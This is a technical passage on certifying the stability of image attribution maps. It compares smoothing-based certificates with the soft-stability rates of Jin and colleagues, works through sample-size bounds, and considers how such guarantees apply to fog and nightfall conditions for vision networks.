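Adding more noise doesn't solve this. Covering a brightness change of one level at $\tau=0.75$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than twice the range from black to white, and no network could recognise a picture through that much noise. A stricter vote would extend the radius a little, but it needs more copies. At $\tau=0.95$, Anani and colleagues could certify nothing with 100 copies, because even unanimous agreement would occur with probability $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$ for a pixel with a true share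 of 0.95, above the permitted 0.001.

The certificate also applies to the smoothed and thresholded map, not to the original. The earlier certificates that Anani and colleagues review mostly put a bound on a single similarity score for the whole map, such as top-$k$ overlap. They too cover only pixel changes of limited size, and fog and nightfall far exceed those limits.

### Certifying that the selected evidence is enough

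Some guarantees called "stability" guarantees apply to the network's label rather than the attribution map. They guarantee that if only the regions selected by an attribution are visible, the label will stay the same when a few of the hidden regions are revealed.

Xue and colleagues (2023) call an explanation *incrementally stable* up to a radius $r$ if revealing any $r$ or fewer extra regions leaves the label unchanged. Checking every combination is usually impossible, so they replace the network with a smoothed version, which averages the network's outputs over copies of the image that keep each region with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more region affects only the copies that keep it, so each class score, which lies between 0 and 1, changes by at most $\lambda$. If the top class leads by $g$, revealing $r$ regions can't change the label as long as $2r\lambda<g$.

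The margin is at most 1, so the method can't certify more than $1/(2\lambda)$ extra regions. With $\lambda=0.25$, that limit is two regions, and the network's input images are missing three-quarters of their regions, which lowers its accuracy. The guarantee applies to the smoothed network, not the original.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask instead how often the label survives. Their *soft stability* rate is

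$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\bigl[f(x\odot\alpha')\ \text{and}\ f(x\odot\alpha)\ \text{give the same label}\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ marks the selected regions, $x\odot\alpha$ is the picture with everything else hidden, and $\alpha'$ adds a random set of at most $r$ regions. (This $\tau_r$ is unrelated to the threshold $\tau$ above.) Estimating it requires no smoothing and no access to the inside of the network:

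1. Hide everything outside the selected regions and record the label.
2. Pick at random one of all the possible sets of up to $r$ hidden regions, and reveal it.
3. Record whether the label stays the same.
4. Repeat $N$ times and take the share of repeats in which it did.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

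$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this takes 150 samples. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 quadruples the number to 600, but keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and reducing the chance of failure $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it only to 265.

Jin and colleagues also offer a shorter test for incremental stability, which they call "hard" stability. If 22 random additions all keep the label, then with 90% confidence no more than 10% of the possible additions change it. This certificate is weaker than the word "hard" suggests. In their image tests, the attribution selected 49 of 196 patches, which leaves 10,879 possible sets of up to two hidden patches. Even when the test is passed, more than a thousand of these sets could change the label.

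Jin and colleagues tested a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, partly because they choose regions by masking the picture and the test masks it too. Every method did better than a random selection. They did not test Grad-CAM. Their estimates remained informative when they revealed many more patches than the older method could certify. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, usually raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, most clearly for the ResNets.

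A low rate can mean that the selected patches leave out nearby evidence that could overturn the prediction. In one of their examples, the patches that LIME selected were enough for the transformer to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more changed the label to "coral reef".

Every sample used to calculate soft stability comes from the same photograph with the same selected regions, so soft stability does not certify that the map will stay the same when the scene changes. A map that selects a coyote's head at noon and one that selects the branches behind it at dusk could both have a rate of 0.95, even though they have no regions in common.

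One could still use the test to compare conditions by applying the regions selected at noon to an aligned photograph from dusk. If the network still outputs "coyote" at a high rate, those regions are still sufficient, although the network may also be using something new. For steering, the criterion would change from "same label" to "within the steering tolerance". Jin and colleagues' theoretical analysis already uses a numerical tolerance of this kind.

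The same sampling bound could also give a limited guarantee about the map itself. An engineer could render one simulated view under 150 randomly chosen combinations of fog and light, and measure the share in which the map's top five regions stay the same as in clear daylight. With 90% confidence, the measured share would be within 0.1 of the true share for the simulator's mixture of conditions. The guarantee would not extend to real fog or to other views, and the engineer would still need a deletion test to decide which changes were errors.
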